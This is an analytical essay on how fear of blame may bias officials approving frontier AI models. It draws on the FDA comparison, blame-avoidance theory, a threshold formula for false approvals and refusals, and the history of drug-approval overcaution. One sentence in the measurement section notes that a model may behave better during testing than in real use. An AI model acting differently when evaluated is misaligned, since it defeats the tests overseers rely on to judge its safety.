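# Blame-avoidance incentives for officials who approve frontier AI models

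## The decision to release a frontier model and the two ways to get it wrong

Officials who approve frontier AI models review test results and decide whether to allow, refuse or delay a powerful new model's public release. If an official approves a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital network, reporters and legislators will want to know who approved it. If the official instead holds back a model that would have been safe, its developer, and perhaps the country, loses customers, talent or capability to rivals who did not have to wait. People can blame the official for this lost competitiveness too. Blame in both cases is a public judgement that a named person or body caused a loss and should have acted otherwise.

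A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list four usual traits: frontier systems can do many kinds of task, cost more to develop than other AI, can be used for harm as well as good, and pose risks to whole systems such as an economy. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a long history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the comparison between AI and drugs appears throughout most of the debate.

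### Approval, reporting, audits and emergency powers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for an FDA-like regime for AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials in the Trump administration made the same comparison in the run-up to an executive order of June 2026. The order itself rules out such a regime. The FDA oversees new drugs through approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. Carpenter and Ezell define the term slightly more broadly, to include regimes in which the regulator controls steps other than release.

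They insist on combining testing with a veto because a firm that needs approval will run the trials the regulator asks for, in the way the regulator asks for them. The regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich firm has a reason to behave well toward the regulators who will judge its next drug. The trials account for most of the system's cost, and the final decision accounts for very little.

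Approval regulation also affects blame, because a critic can later point out that the official both saw the evidence before the release and had the power to stop it. Under other kinds of oversight, the official lacks either that early evidence or that power.

Reporting requirements alone do not give the government power to block a release. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later repealed, required developers to send certain test results to the government but did not require government approval before a release. The EU's AI Act does require some systems to be checked against set standards before high-risk uses begin. Carpenter and Ezell still distinguish this from a system in which a regulator demands experiments and then rules on the results.

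Companies can also hire auditors without giving them a veto over releases. On December 6, 2026, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. None of the commitments Stan lists would let an auditor stop a release. The pledges add dates to a September accord that Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described as self-regulation.

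Emergency powers have the opposite gap, because they let officials block a model but don't require routine testing beforehand. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that these powers might let the government restrict a dangerous model once an emergency exists, whereas approval regulation tries to prevent the emergency long before. They use aviation and nuclear power as precedents, alongside drugs. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production, and the nuclear regulator requires one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI regulator could likewise require separate approval for training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and offering access to it over the internet.

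Approval and emergency powers also differ in what happens when the official does nothing. Under approval regulation, a developer cannot release a model until an official approves it, whereas an emergency power lets the release go ahead unless an official intervenes. An official who hopes to escape notice by doing nothing will therefore block the release in the first system and allow it in the second.

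### Why AI is a poor fit for drug-style approval

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug-approval model would transfer easily to frontier AI, for reasons that concern what the approving official can know and control.

Drug approval depends on a stable product. Patients all take the same molecule that the company registered, so the regulator can pool evidence from thousands of patients. A frontier model is easier to alter. A developer or customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or surround it with software that gives it new tools, and either step can change what it can do. It is unclear when an altered model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. It is also unclear who should apply, because the company that deploys a model often did not build it and knows less about it than the company that did.

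The US government has already had to decide which models to cover. Under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model with alarming skills in biology but modest ones in hacking would apparently not be covered. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported a further exemption for cheaper models whose developers release them openly. There may be good reasons for this exemption, but openly released models are also the hardest to recall after a mistake.

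Measurement is a worse problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, how to detect the damage, and, because they have enough patients, roughly how often it occurs. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell see two deeper kinds of ignorance. Officials may be able to list the possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to imagine the harm at all. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, has the same weakness because testers mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. A model may also behave better during testing than in use.

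Test methods have improved since 2024, but so have the models. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risk from AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI, the unit of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models (called CAISI until that autumn). A month later the evaluation group METR reported that some capabilities were becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concerns the skills a model would need to speed up AI research, so its finding may not apply to chemistry or hacking. Still, it is a reason to doubt that time alone will solve the testing problem.

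Regulators must also make sure that firms carry out the tests, and even established regulators struggle with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing on that scale exists for AI.

Enforcement is the remaining difficulty. A laboratory might train a model secretly or move to a country with looser rules. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it, but this will help less if training costs keep falling. Weak enforcement also limits what a refusal achieves. If a foreign rival releases an equally capable model the next month, the official's refusal will have prevented little of the harm and will still have had its drawbacks.

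Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude from this that approval of AI models is impossible. They point out that the FDA's own powers grew slowly. Under the 1906 drug law, the government could take a bad medicine off the market but could not block new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. An AI regulator might start with lighter rules and learn from them in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a bad plan if the experience is a catastrophe. For now, an official who approves frontier models would have weaker evidence than a drug reviewer has. The official would therefore make more mistakes of both kinds, and would find it harder to prove afterwards that a decision was reasonable.

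### The two errors

The official can approve or refuse, and the model can turn out to be harmful or safe, which gives four outcomes.

| | Release would do serious harm | Release would do more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Official approves** | False approval: the public suffers the harm | Correct approval: the public gets the benefit |
| **Official refuses, restricts or delays** | Correct refusal: the harm does not happen | False refusal: the public loses the benefit, and rivals may gain |

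A false approval allows the release of a model that then does serious harm. A false refusal blocks, restricts or delays a model whose release would have done more good than harm. Delaying a model or releasing it only to a short list of trusted customers therefore counts as a refusal, although a month's delay is usually much less harmful than a ban. Writers on regulation often call these mistakes type I and type II errors, but which is which depends on whether the analyst starts by presuming the product safe or unsafe.

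Approving a harmful model and refusing a beneficial one are both errors defined by their results, so an official can make either one after weighing the evidence carefully. The same model can also make both decisions errors. A model might save many lives in medicine and also contribute to a terrible attack. Critics would then have grounds to blame an official who approved it for the attack, or one who refused it for the lives not saved.

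A little arithmetic shows how blame could distort the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful, *H* the public loss if a harmful model gets out, and *B* the public benefit of releasing a safe one. Someone who cares only about the public should approve when the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit:

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

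If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the official should approve any model with less than a 10% chance of being harmful. Now suppose the official also dreads blame, with a weight of *A* for a false approval and *R* for a false refusal, in the same units. The cut-off becomes

*p* < (*B* + *R*) / (*B* + *R* + *H* + *A*).

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the cut-off is 10% if the official fears no blame. If *A* is 90 and *R* is zero, it drops to 1%, and the official rejects models with a risk between 1% and 10%, even though the public would on balance gain from their release. If *A* is zero and *R* is 8, it rises to 50%, and the official approves models with a risk between 10% and 50%, whose release would on balance harm the public. Blame leaves the cut-off unchanged only when the ratio of *A* to *R* equals the ratio of *H* to *B*. The numbers in this example are invented, and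 nobody may be able to estimate *p* for a frontier model. But the formula distinguishes how much blame an official fears from whether that fear favors approval or refusal, two things that are easily confused.

The central question is whether fear of blame pushes officials towards one of the two errors, and if so which. A further question is whether the rules for making the decision change the push. The decision might belong to one named person or to a committee, and the committee might vote in public or in secret. Such rules leave *H* and *B* alone and alter *A* and *R*. In this simple model, a rule that shrinks both kinds of blame towards zero brings the cut-off back to where the public would want it. A rule that removes only the blame for false approvals could make the official too lax. (Blame may also make officials work harder on the file, which the formula ignores.)

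### Where things stood in December 2026

As of December 6, 2026, no US statute requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. Under the White House order of June 2, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt US competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In practice the executive has gone further. That summer it used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model, which it later cleared. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto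 Licensing System* considers this licensing in practice, but a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two sources are not independent. Congress has three serious bills before it, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would make approval a legal condition of release, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Mark and Scher had concluded a year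 earlier that a real approval regime would need new legislation.

### How much anyone knows about AI officials and blame

Very little has been written about the blame incentives of AI officials. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval would work for AI, and Mark and Scher ask whether it would survive in court. Much of the case therefore has to rest on political scientists' theories of blame, economists' models of regulators and committees, and the record of other regulators, chiefly those who approve drugs and genetically modified crops. The record of AI officials covers a few months and a single administration.

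Drugs and AI also differ in the blame officials face for refusing approval. Few people would accuse a drug agency of giving a foreign power a military advantage by rejecting a new pill, but an official who holds back a frontier model may well face that accusation. Evidence that drug reviewers fear false approvals more than false refusals could therefore overstate how cautious AI officials would be.

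## What blame avoidance is and how to recognise it

Blame requires people to perceive a loss and to see someone as responsible for it. If a regulator rejects a model that would have sped up cancer research, the regulator may be easy to identify, but the patients who lose by the decision will never know that it affected them. After an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, the loss is obvious, but people may not know whom to blame if six agencies were involved in the model's release. Because blame depends on perception, an official can be blamed for harm that the model did not cause, or escape blame for harm that it did cause but that nobody traced back to it.

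Blame avoidance means choosing or presenting a decision to reduce the blame one expects for it. People feel a loss more keenly when it is sudden and hits a recognisable group, and they assign responsibility more easily when one person clearly made the final decision. An official can try to reduce blame by making the loss less keenly felt or responsibility harder to assign.

### Weaver's argument

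In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, meaning that they react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. If a reform gives a million people $100 each and takes $100 each from another million, the losers will be angrier than the winners are grateful, so the politician who passed it will lose more support than they gain. A politician who wants to stay in office should therefore worry about the losers first. Politicians may have other goals, but avoiding blame takes priority because they cannot use their office to pursue those goals once they lose it.

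Several strategies follow from this. Politicians try to keep awkward questions off the agenda. If they can't, they pass the buck by leaving the decision to another body. When something has gone wrong, they look for a scapegoat. When one side of an argument is clearly winning, they join it so that nobody can later single them out for opposing it. Weaver also expects politicians to give up discretion, even where it would have let them claim credit. This last prediction is the oddest, because people usually assume that officials want more power.

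Weaver later distinguished loss aversion from a narrower sense of negativity bias in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013). Loss aversion makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain, while negativity bias in this narrower sense makes people pay more attention to bad news than to good news. The two usually push in the same direction, and the wider sense of negativity bias covers both.

Under the theory, which error an AI official should fear more depends on what people count as a loss. If their starting point is the world before the release, an attack is a loss, while a withheld model is only a gain they never had. Negativity bias would then make false approval much more dangerous for the official than wrongly withholding a model. But people who think of their country as the leader in AI may also count being overtaken as a loss. Negativity bias would then add to the blame for both errors,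 and only evidence could show which brings more blame.

### Three families of strategy

Hood, a political scientist, sorts blame-avoidance strategies into three families in *The Blame Game* (2011). One family, presentational strategies, changes how a decision looks. For example, an official might announce that a model's safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks in testing without mentioning that 1% succeeded.

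Hood uses the term "agency strategies" for avoiding blame by changing who decides. For example, the official could require an outside auditor to sign off on a release, so that the auditor would share the blame if the model later did harm. Officials who decide whether to parole dangerous offenders also face two opposite errors, and they often ask expert commissions to back up their decisions.

Policy strategies change rules or routines so that there is less to blame anyone for. An agency might hold back every model that scores above a fixed threshold on a hacking test. If the rule blocks a harmless model, the official can say that the rule left no choice. But officials can still loosen such rules. Weaver notes that before elections, Swedish and German politicians softened the automatic pension cuts they had set up. An agency under pressure could likewise raise its threshold the week before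 an important American model was due.

Each of these arrangements can also be good government. Outside auditors may know more than the agency does, and a fixed threshold treats all developers alike. The existence of an auditor or a threshold is therefore weak evidence about why somebody wanted it.

### Before and after something goes wrong

Political scientists also distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. In anticipatory blame avoidance, an official acts before there is any scandal, trying to make one less likely and arranging for other people to share the responsibility if one happens. In reactive blame avoidance, the official acts once the accusations are public and tries to limit the damage, such as a resignation or a ruined reputation.

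Officials use different tools at the two stages. Beforehand, they mostly choose the rules and who decides, which takes foresight and the formal authority to reassign responsibility. Afterwards, they mostly have to rely on presentation, because setting up a committee during a scandal convinces few people that the official was never in charge. Argument, popularity and the support of superiors matter more then.

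An official who hands a decision to someone else in advance also gives up the credit if it turns out well, so anticipatory blame avoidance makes most sense in fields where failures attract far more notice than successes. Once a scandal has begun, the official has little credit left to protect and will put all their effort into defending themselves.

Officials decide whether to approve a model before any harm occurs, so most of the blame avoidance that could distort their decision is anticipatory. This kind is harder to observe because it happens out of public view and, if it works, there is no scandal to study. Researchers have to infer it, for instance by checking whether buck-passing arrangements are more common in riskier policy fields, or by tracing how a particular arrangement came about.

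### Evidence for negativity bias

*Negative media reporting and its effects on performance information use* (Lindermüller, Sohn and Hirsch, 2021) describes a 2015 experiment by Olsen that demonstrates the narrower kind of negativity bias. Olsen gave some citizens a hospital's patient satisfaction rate, 90%, and gave others the dissatisfaction rate, 10%. The two figures are logically equivalent, but people who saw the 10% judged the service more negatively. The experiment tested the effect of wording, so it does not show that voters punish losses more than they reward gains.

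James and John (2007), whose study Lindermüller and colleagues also describe, found a pattern closer to Weaver's claim. Voters in English local government punished officeholders for extremely poor services but did not reward them for extremely good ones. An experiment by James (2011) found that poor past performance changed citizens' expectations of a service more than excellent past performance did.

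The evidence on national economies is more mixed. Owen (2008), in *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change*, pointed out that researchers who study the economy and voting across whole electorates have found the asymmetry, while those who survey individual voters tend to find none. If the surveys are right, Weaver's first step is weaker than it looks, at least for economic conditions.

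The evidence for this bias is stronger for the press. Several studies have found that journalists report more on public-sector failures than on successes. They may do so because exposing problems is part of their job, because bad news attracts readers, or because they share the bias themselves. The reason hardly matters for an official who reviews AI models. Reporters and legislators are likely to reach the official long before voters do, so a bias in what they notice may be enough to create an incentive to avoid blame.

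Even politicians respond to more than blame. In a 2015 survey experiment, Nielsen and Baekgaard showed Danish councillors information about how well schools were performing. Both low and high performance made the councillors more favourable to spending on schools, while average performance made them less favourable. A later study of Flemish city councillors found the same pattern. Extra money for weak schools is consistent with blame avoidance, since councillors may fear parents' anger, but blame avoidance alone would not predict extra money for strong schools, which looks more like rewarding success or sharing in its credit.

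### Does passing the buck work?

The strategies could fail even if the bias is real. Weaver later judged that one of them, handing a hard decision to a commission, fails far more often than it succeeds. The Bowles-Simpson commission on the US deficit, for example, could not muster the supermajority it needed to submit its recommendations formally to Congress. But a commission on US Social Security did lay the ground for the 1983 law that stabilised the programme's finances, and several rounds of commissions closed military bases that no legislator wanted to vote to close.

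These commissions failed to produce a policy, but they may still have protected the politicians who appointed them, since a deadlock can suit a politician who wants the question to go away. Under approval regulation, however, a deadlocked panel has in effect refused the model.

Laboratory experiments find that delegating a choice can shift some of the blame to the person who makes it. Real scandals last longer than laboratory sessions, and in research summarised by Hertie School's *blame games*, Bach and Wegrich followed how the public assigns blame as a scandal unfolds. Politicians came into focus only gradually, and they responded in a typical sequence, shifting responsibility to others as they went. This tactic became less effective over time. Bach and Wegrich also found that complex delegation tended to limit blame shifting, even though it gives politicians more people to blame.

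Accepting blame may even harm an official less than deflecting it. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) uses survey experiments, some with stylised cases and some with real ones, to compare elected executives who accepted responsibility after a crisis with those who shifted it to others. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support, apparently because people came to see them as better leaders.

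This seriously weakens the idea that officials gain by blaming someone else, but the evidence has limits. The experiments concern elected leaders, who can make a public show of taking charge. A civil servant who says "I approved it" has no such opportunity, and a superior may treat the admission as grounds for dismissal. Miller and Reeves also found that executives do better still if no crisis occurs, so an official who reads their results might give up on excuses but still refuse a risky model to avoid a crisis. Officials' decisions also depend more on what they believe about blame than on what is true, and many may believe that deflecting it works.

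### Politicians and career officials

Weaver's argument depends on officials needing votes, but most people who review AI models are not elected. Career officials instead risk losing promotion, professional standing, freedom to work without interference, and perhaps a good job after leaving government. Political appointees don't face voters either, but they depend on a politician who does and who may find it convenient to dismiss them.

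The way politicians treat career officials is one reason to expect the theory to apply to officials too. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Nielsen and Moynihan found that elected officials were more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible for results after seeing performance data, but only when the data showed poor performance. If politicians behave this way, career officials can expect more blame for failures than praise for successes, which would give them a motive to avoid blame even if voters had no negativity bias.

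Some evidence also suggests that unelected staff respond to blame. Charbonneau and Bellavance (2012) studied performance reports by Canadian public managers and found that managers offered justifications significantly more often when their municipality had done badly. This is mild, reactive blame avoidance, and it doesn't show that managers make different decisions beforehand.

Lindermüller and colleagues studied decisions more directly. They recruited graduate students with several years of work experience in the German public sector and asked them to play a public manager in a town that owned two hospitals. Every participant saw performance figures for both hospitals, one of which did worse on some measures. Some participants also read quotations from media reports that portrayed public hospitals negatively. Participants then decided how much to spend on each hospital, while software tracked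 which figures they looked at.

People who had read the critical press reports were willing to spend more overall, especially on the weaker hospital. They also paid more attention to that hospital's performance figures before deciding. The figures were the same with and without the criticism, so the press reports must have changed how people used them.

It is harder to say whether the participants acted out of fear of blame. No journalist was going to write about them, and someone who reads that hospitals are failing may simply conclude that the problem is worse than the figures suggest. A conscientious manager might also help the weaker hospital. Lindermüller and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent with blame avoidance, which seems about right. Deciding to spend money is also not much like deciding to approve a product. Press criticism of a harmful AI release might make reviewers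 stricter, or it might lead them to ask for a bigger testing budget instead.

Evidence from regulators is thinner. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied how six British systems for regulating risks responded to demands for more openness. Only three came under substantial pressure, and their responses varied. The overall pattern fitted a mixture of two explanations. One is that organisations respond to pressure in stages, with an emphasis on preventing blame. The other, which Hood and Rothstein call autopoietic, is that they follow their own internal logic. So blame seems to matter to regulators, alongside habits that have little to do with it. Three cases about openness cannot show how strongly blame would affect a decision to approve a product.

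The evidence makes it likely that career officials care about blame, but it is much less clear how far they would distort a decision to avoid it.

### A month's delay

Suppose an official has test results showing that a new model is better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software, and that its safeguards held up in most of the tests. The official delays the release by a month and says that the agency needs more time to protect the public.

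An official who delays approving a frontier model may be avoiding blame. The delay could also come from sincere caution, where the official acts on an honest view of the risk, or from capture, where a regulator serves the interests of an industry or a firm instead of the public's. Or the official may care about the agency's reputation with the legislators, companies and experts it depends on. Any of these four motives could produce the same delay and the same press release, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

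| Explanation | What the official gains from the month | What would favour this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere caution | Time for tests or repairs that could prevent harm | The official names a test that could change the decision, and ends the delay early if the result is good |
| Blame avoidance | Proof, if harm follows, that the model did not go straight through | The month brings no new evidence, and delays grow when the press is watching even though test results are the same |
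| Capture by industry | A benefit for a firm that has influence over the official | A favoured firm's models pass quickly with similar results |
| Care for the agency's reputation | Protection of the agency's standing | The official accepts personal criticism to spare the agency, and would order the same delay anonymously |

Capture is the least natural explanation for the delay, because a captured regulator would normally approve the applicant's model quickly. It could still explain the delay if the firm influencing the regulator were a competitor with its own launch planned for that month.

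Sincere caution and blame avoidance are much harder to separate. Suppose the official begins delaying models just after newspapers report that criminals used an earlier one to rob a bank. The official may fear similar headlines, but may also have learned from the robbery what such models can do. A scandal unrelated to the models, such as one over an official's expenses, would be a better test. If delays grew longer during such a scandal, sincere caution would be a poor explanation, though the official might be protecting the agency as well as their own career.

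Protecting the agency's reputation overlaps with avoiding personal blame because the public may blame the agency as a whole. The two motives lead to different behaviour when the official's interests conflict with the agency's. An official mainly concerned with personal blame will be tempted to say that the agency's testers missed a problem. One who cares more about the agency will defend the testers, and may even approve a model quickly to show that the agency can keep to a timetable.

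Blame avoidance can lead to approval as well as delay, so delay should not be treated as its defining sign. An official who expects the developer to complain loudly may approve a doubtful AI model to avoid the complaint, as regulators do in an economic model by Clare Leaver. Blame avoidance can also be useful, because fear of a hostile hearing may lead the official to order a test that finds a real flaw.

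In the cut-off formula, sincere caution depends on the risk and the public's stakes (*p*, *H* and *B*), while blame avoidance depends on the two kinds of blame (*A* and *R*). A cleaner test would therefore keep the evidence about the model fixed and change only the blame. Researchers could adapt the hospital experiment by giving experienced reviewers identical test reports on an invented model. A third of the reviewers would also read press attacks on an official who had approved a harmful product, a third would read attacks on one who had held back a safe product, and the rest would read neither. The attacks would have to concern a field far from AI, so that reviewers could not treat them as evidence about the model's risks. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the same reviewers' decisions on similar models before and after their agency started publishing their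 names.

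## Why officials might refuse too much, and the evidence from drug approval

Since the 1970s, critics of the FDA have argued that its officials refuse or delay useful drugs because they fear blame for harmful ones. Opponents of AI licensing now make the same argument about officials who would approve frontier models. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If an official approves a product that does harm, other people can usually identify the victims.
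2. If an official refuses a product that would have helped, hardly anyone can identify the victims, and most victims never find out.
3. The press, the public and legislators blame officials for harm to victims they can identify.
4. Officials make whichever decision they expect to bring them less blame.
5. Officials therefore refuse some products that society should want.

Klein and Tabarrok illustrate this in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* with a boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television reporters film him in his hospital bed, and when he dies they interview his parents. If he instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors will probably never know that the drug could have saved him. The two economists add that approving a bad drug is a mistake that tends to get corrected, because it leads to complaints, lawsuits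 and medical reviews, while a good drug can wait for years without anyone pressing for its release.

### The official's threshold

Suppose for the moment that an official cares about blame and nothing else. As before, *p* is the risk of harm, and *A* and *R* are the blame for a false approval and a false refusal. Approving the product brings an expected blame of *p* × *A*, and refusing it brings (1 − *p*) × *R*. The official refuses when

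*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

This is the earlier cut-off formula with the public's stakes, *H* and *B*, set to zero. If *A* is 100 and *R* is 5, the official refuses anything with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. Suppose society would lose 100 from a false approval and 25 from a false refusal. Its threshold is then 25 / 125, or 20%, so the official wrongly refuses every product with a risk between 4.8% and 20%. For a product with a 10% risk, the official's expected blame is 10 for approval and 4.5 for refusal, so the official refuses. Society's expected loss is 10 from approval and 22.5 from refusal, so approval would be better for society.

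Few officials are that selfish. An official who weighed the public's losses and personal blame equally would have a threshold of 30 / 230, or 13%. They would still be too strict, but would wrongly refuse far fewer products.

The first two premises explain why *R* might be so much smaller than *A*. Suppose people would be equally angry about both kinds of victim if they knew about them, but learn about the victims of a refusal only one time in twenty. *R* is then 5. If campaigners publicize more of these victims, so that people learn about them one time in four, *R* rises to 25 and the official's threshold matches society's. If people learn about them one time in two, the official's threshold rises to 33%, and the official starts approving products that society should refuse.

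The conclusion also depends on how bad the harm could be. An official can lose only one job and one reputation, so there is a ceiling on *A*, but a frontier model might do much more damage than any drug. If society's loss from a false approval were 2,000 instead of 100, its threshold would fall to about 1.2%. The official who refuses everything above 4.8% would then be too lax, despite fearing blame for approvals twenty times as much as blame for refusals. (All these numbers are invented.)

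### How the argument developed

The modern FDA owes much of its power to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in the countries where it was sold. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer in charge of the application, held it up while she looked into reports of nerve damage, so the drug never went on sale in the United States. She received a presidential medal. Congress then passed the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Under the previous law, an application took effect unless the FDA rejected it.

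Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the harm this did in a 1973 study. He found that companies had introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and only 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib, an economics website. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported his findings that the share of ineffective drugs had not fallen and that the cost of developing a drug had doubled. Peltzman estimated the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year. Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek*, but a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive described policymakers' reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

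In August 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, responded to this argument at a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974). He said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and was worldwide. He also said that most of the missing drugs would have offered little or no improvement on existing ones, and that drugs offering a real advance had arrived at a fairly steady rate since the mid-1950s. The FDA had rated the drugs itself and called its ratings tentative. Schmidt conceded that the slowdown was somewhat greater in the United States than in other advanced countries. A Peltzman effect is therefore still possible, though it is probably smaller than the fall from 43 to 16 suggests.

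Even if Peltzman's numbers are all correct, they measure the effects of a law. A rule that companies must prove their drugs work will reduce the number of new drugs even if the officials who apply it do not fear blame. Showing that fear of blame reduced the number further would require evidence about the officials.

In 1974, Schmidt said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA's failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count (quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*). He thought his staff could hardly miss the message, and described the pressure to reject drugs as intense and apparently growing.

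Schmidt had his own reasons to complain about Congress, which was investigating his agency at the time. But he was in a good position to know which hearings it had held, and his remark is the best evidence for the third premise. In his prepared statement to the Senate that August, he also admitted that in hard cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety".

Later critics tried to count the deaths caused by delay. *Deadly Overcaution*, which the institute, a free-market think tank, published around 1990, asks how many people died waiting for each drug that the FDA announces will save lives. Its main example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs that the agency held back for most of a decade, partly because it suspected that some of them caused tumours. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, estimated that one of them could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Of the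 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 had already been on sale in Britain, for more than five years on average.

Such counts show that delay can kill. They are less useful for deciding how long a review should take, because they treat the whole wait as waste. Finding dangers takes time, so the relevant loss comes only from the part of the delay in which the FDA learned nothing useful. The counts are also based on drugs that turned out well, which the reviewers could not have known in advance.

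### The argument against an "FDA for AI"

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced AI models only once they were "proven safe", as with drugs. The White House chief of staff soon softened the message. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in reply, attributes FDA officials' caution to the fact that people blame them for a drug's unexpected effects but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a medicine, because one general-purpose model might help to read scans, find software flaws and speed up research.

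If a model has thousands of uses, blocking it does a little harm across many of them, and few of the people harmed will trace their loss to a regulator. The second premise may therefore hold better for AI than for drugs.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models often become obsolete. But those years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, and the FDA's review takes up only a small part of that time. Even at the end of the 1980s, when critics thought the agency scandalously slow, the average review took under three years. The essay also dates the approval of the beta blocker propranolol for angina to 1978, but the Senate's record from 1974 includes FDA papers on that approval.

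Some people who lose out when a model is delayed also know what they are missing, because its developer may have already announced it and signed up customers. The loss is more obvious when officials withdraw a model that people already use, since those people know what it did for them. The argument from drug approval fits best when a model is never released and the public never hears of it.

Some opponents of AI vetting rely much less on this argument. In a 2026 critique, the Cato Institute mainly worries that officials would punish companies they disliked and that nobody would know what standard a model had to meet. It also dislikes FDA-style approval, but considers it more predictable than the White House's informal process. Officials in such an informal process might refuse too much, but for political reasons rather than because of how visible the victims are.

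### When patients can see the delay

AIDS is the standard exception to the second premise. Many people with the disease knew they were dying, knew which drugs were in trials and knew each other. In October 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency made it easier for patients to take promising drugs before approval, let people import some unapproved medicines for their own use, and began to accept trial data from community programmes.

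*Deadly Overcaution* attributes these changes to the political strength of gay organisations and calls them minor. That probably understates them, since the public outcry over HIV also contributed to the reforms of the 1990s, according to *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008). But protest does not explain every fast decision. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, the year before the demonstration, after a review of only 107 days.

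Klein and Tabarrok accept that AIDS was an exception but consider it a rare one. They also think that officials got off lightly because they could say they were just doing their job. Such exceptions look less rare today. At a Senate hearing in 2016, the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, urged the FDA to approve a drug for it (Brennan 2016, *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues*). She and her son were as easy to identify as Tommy and his parents. The agency approved the drug that September over the objections of some of its own reviewers.

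Congress has changed too. Schmidt could not find one congressional inquiry into a failure to approve a drug, but at a House hearing in July 2026 the senior Democrat on the health subcommittee complained about two obstructed products. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, DeGette (2026) criticised the FDA for initially refusing to review an mRNA flu vaccine and for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. She blamed ideology and erratic leadership, and did not accuse the agency of general overcaution. The hearing's title referred to maintaining American leadership in biomedical innovation, so worries about lost competitiveness are not unique to AI.

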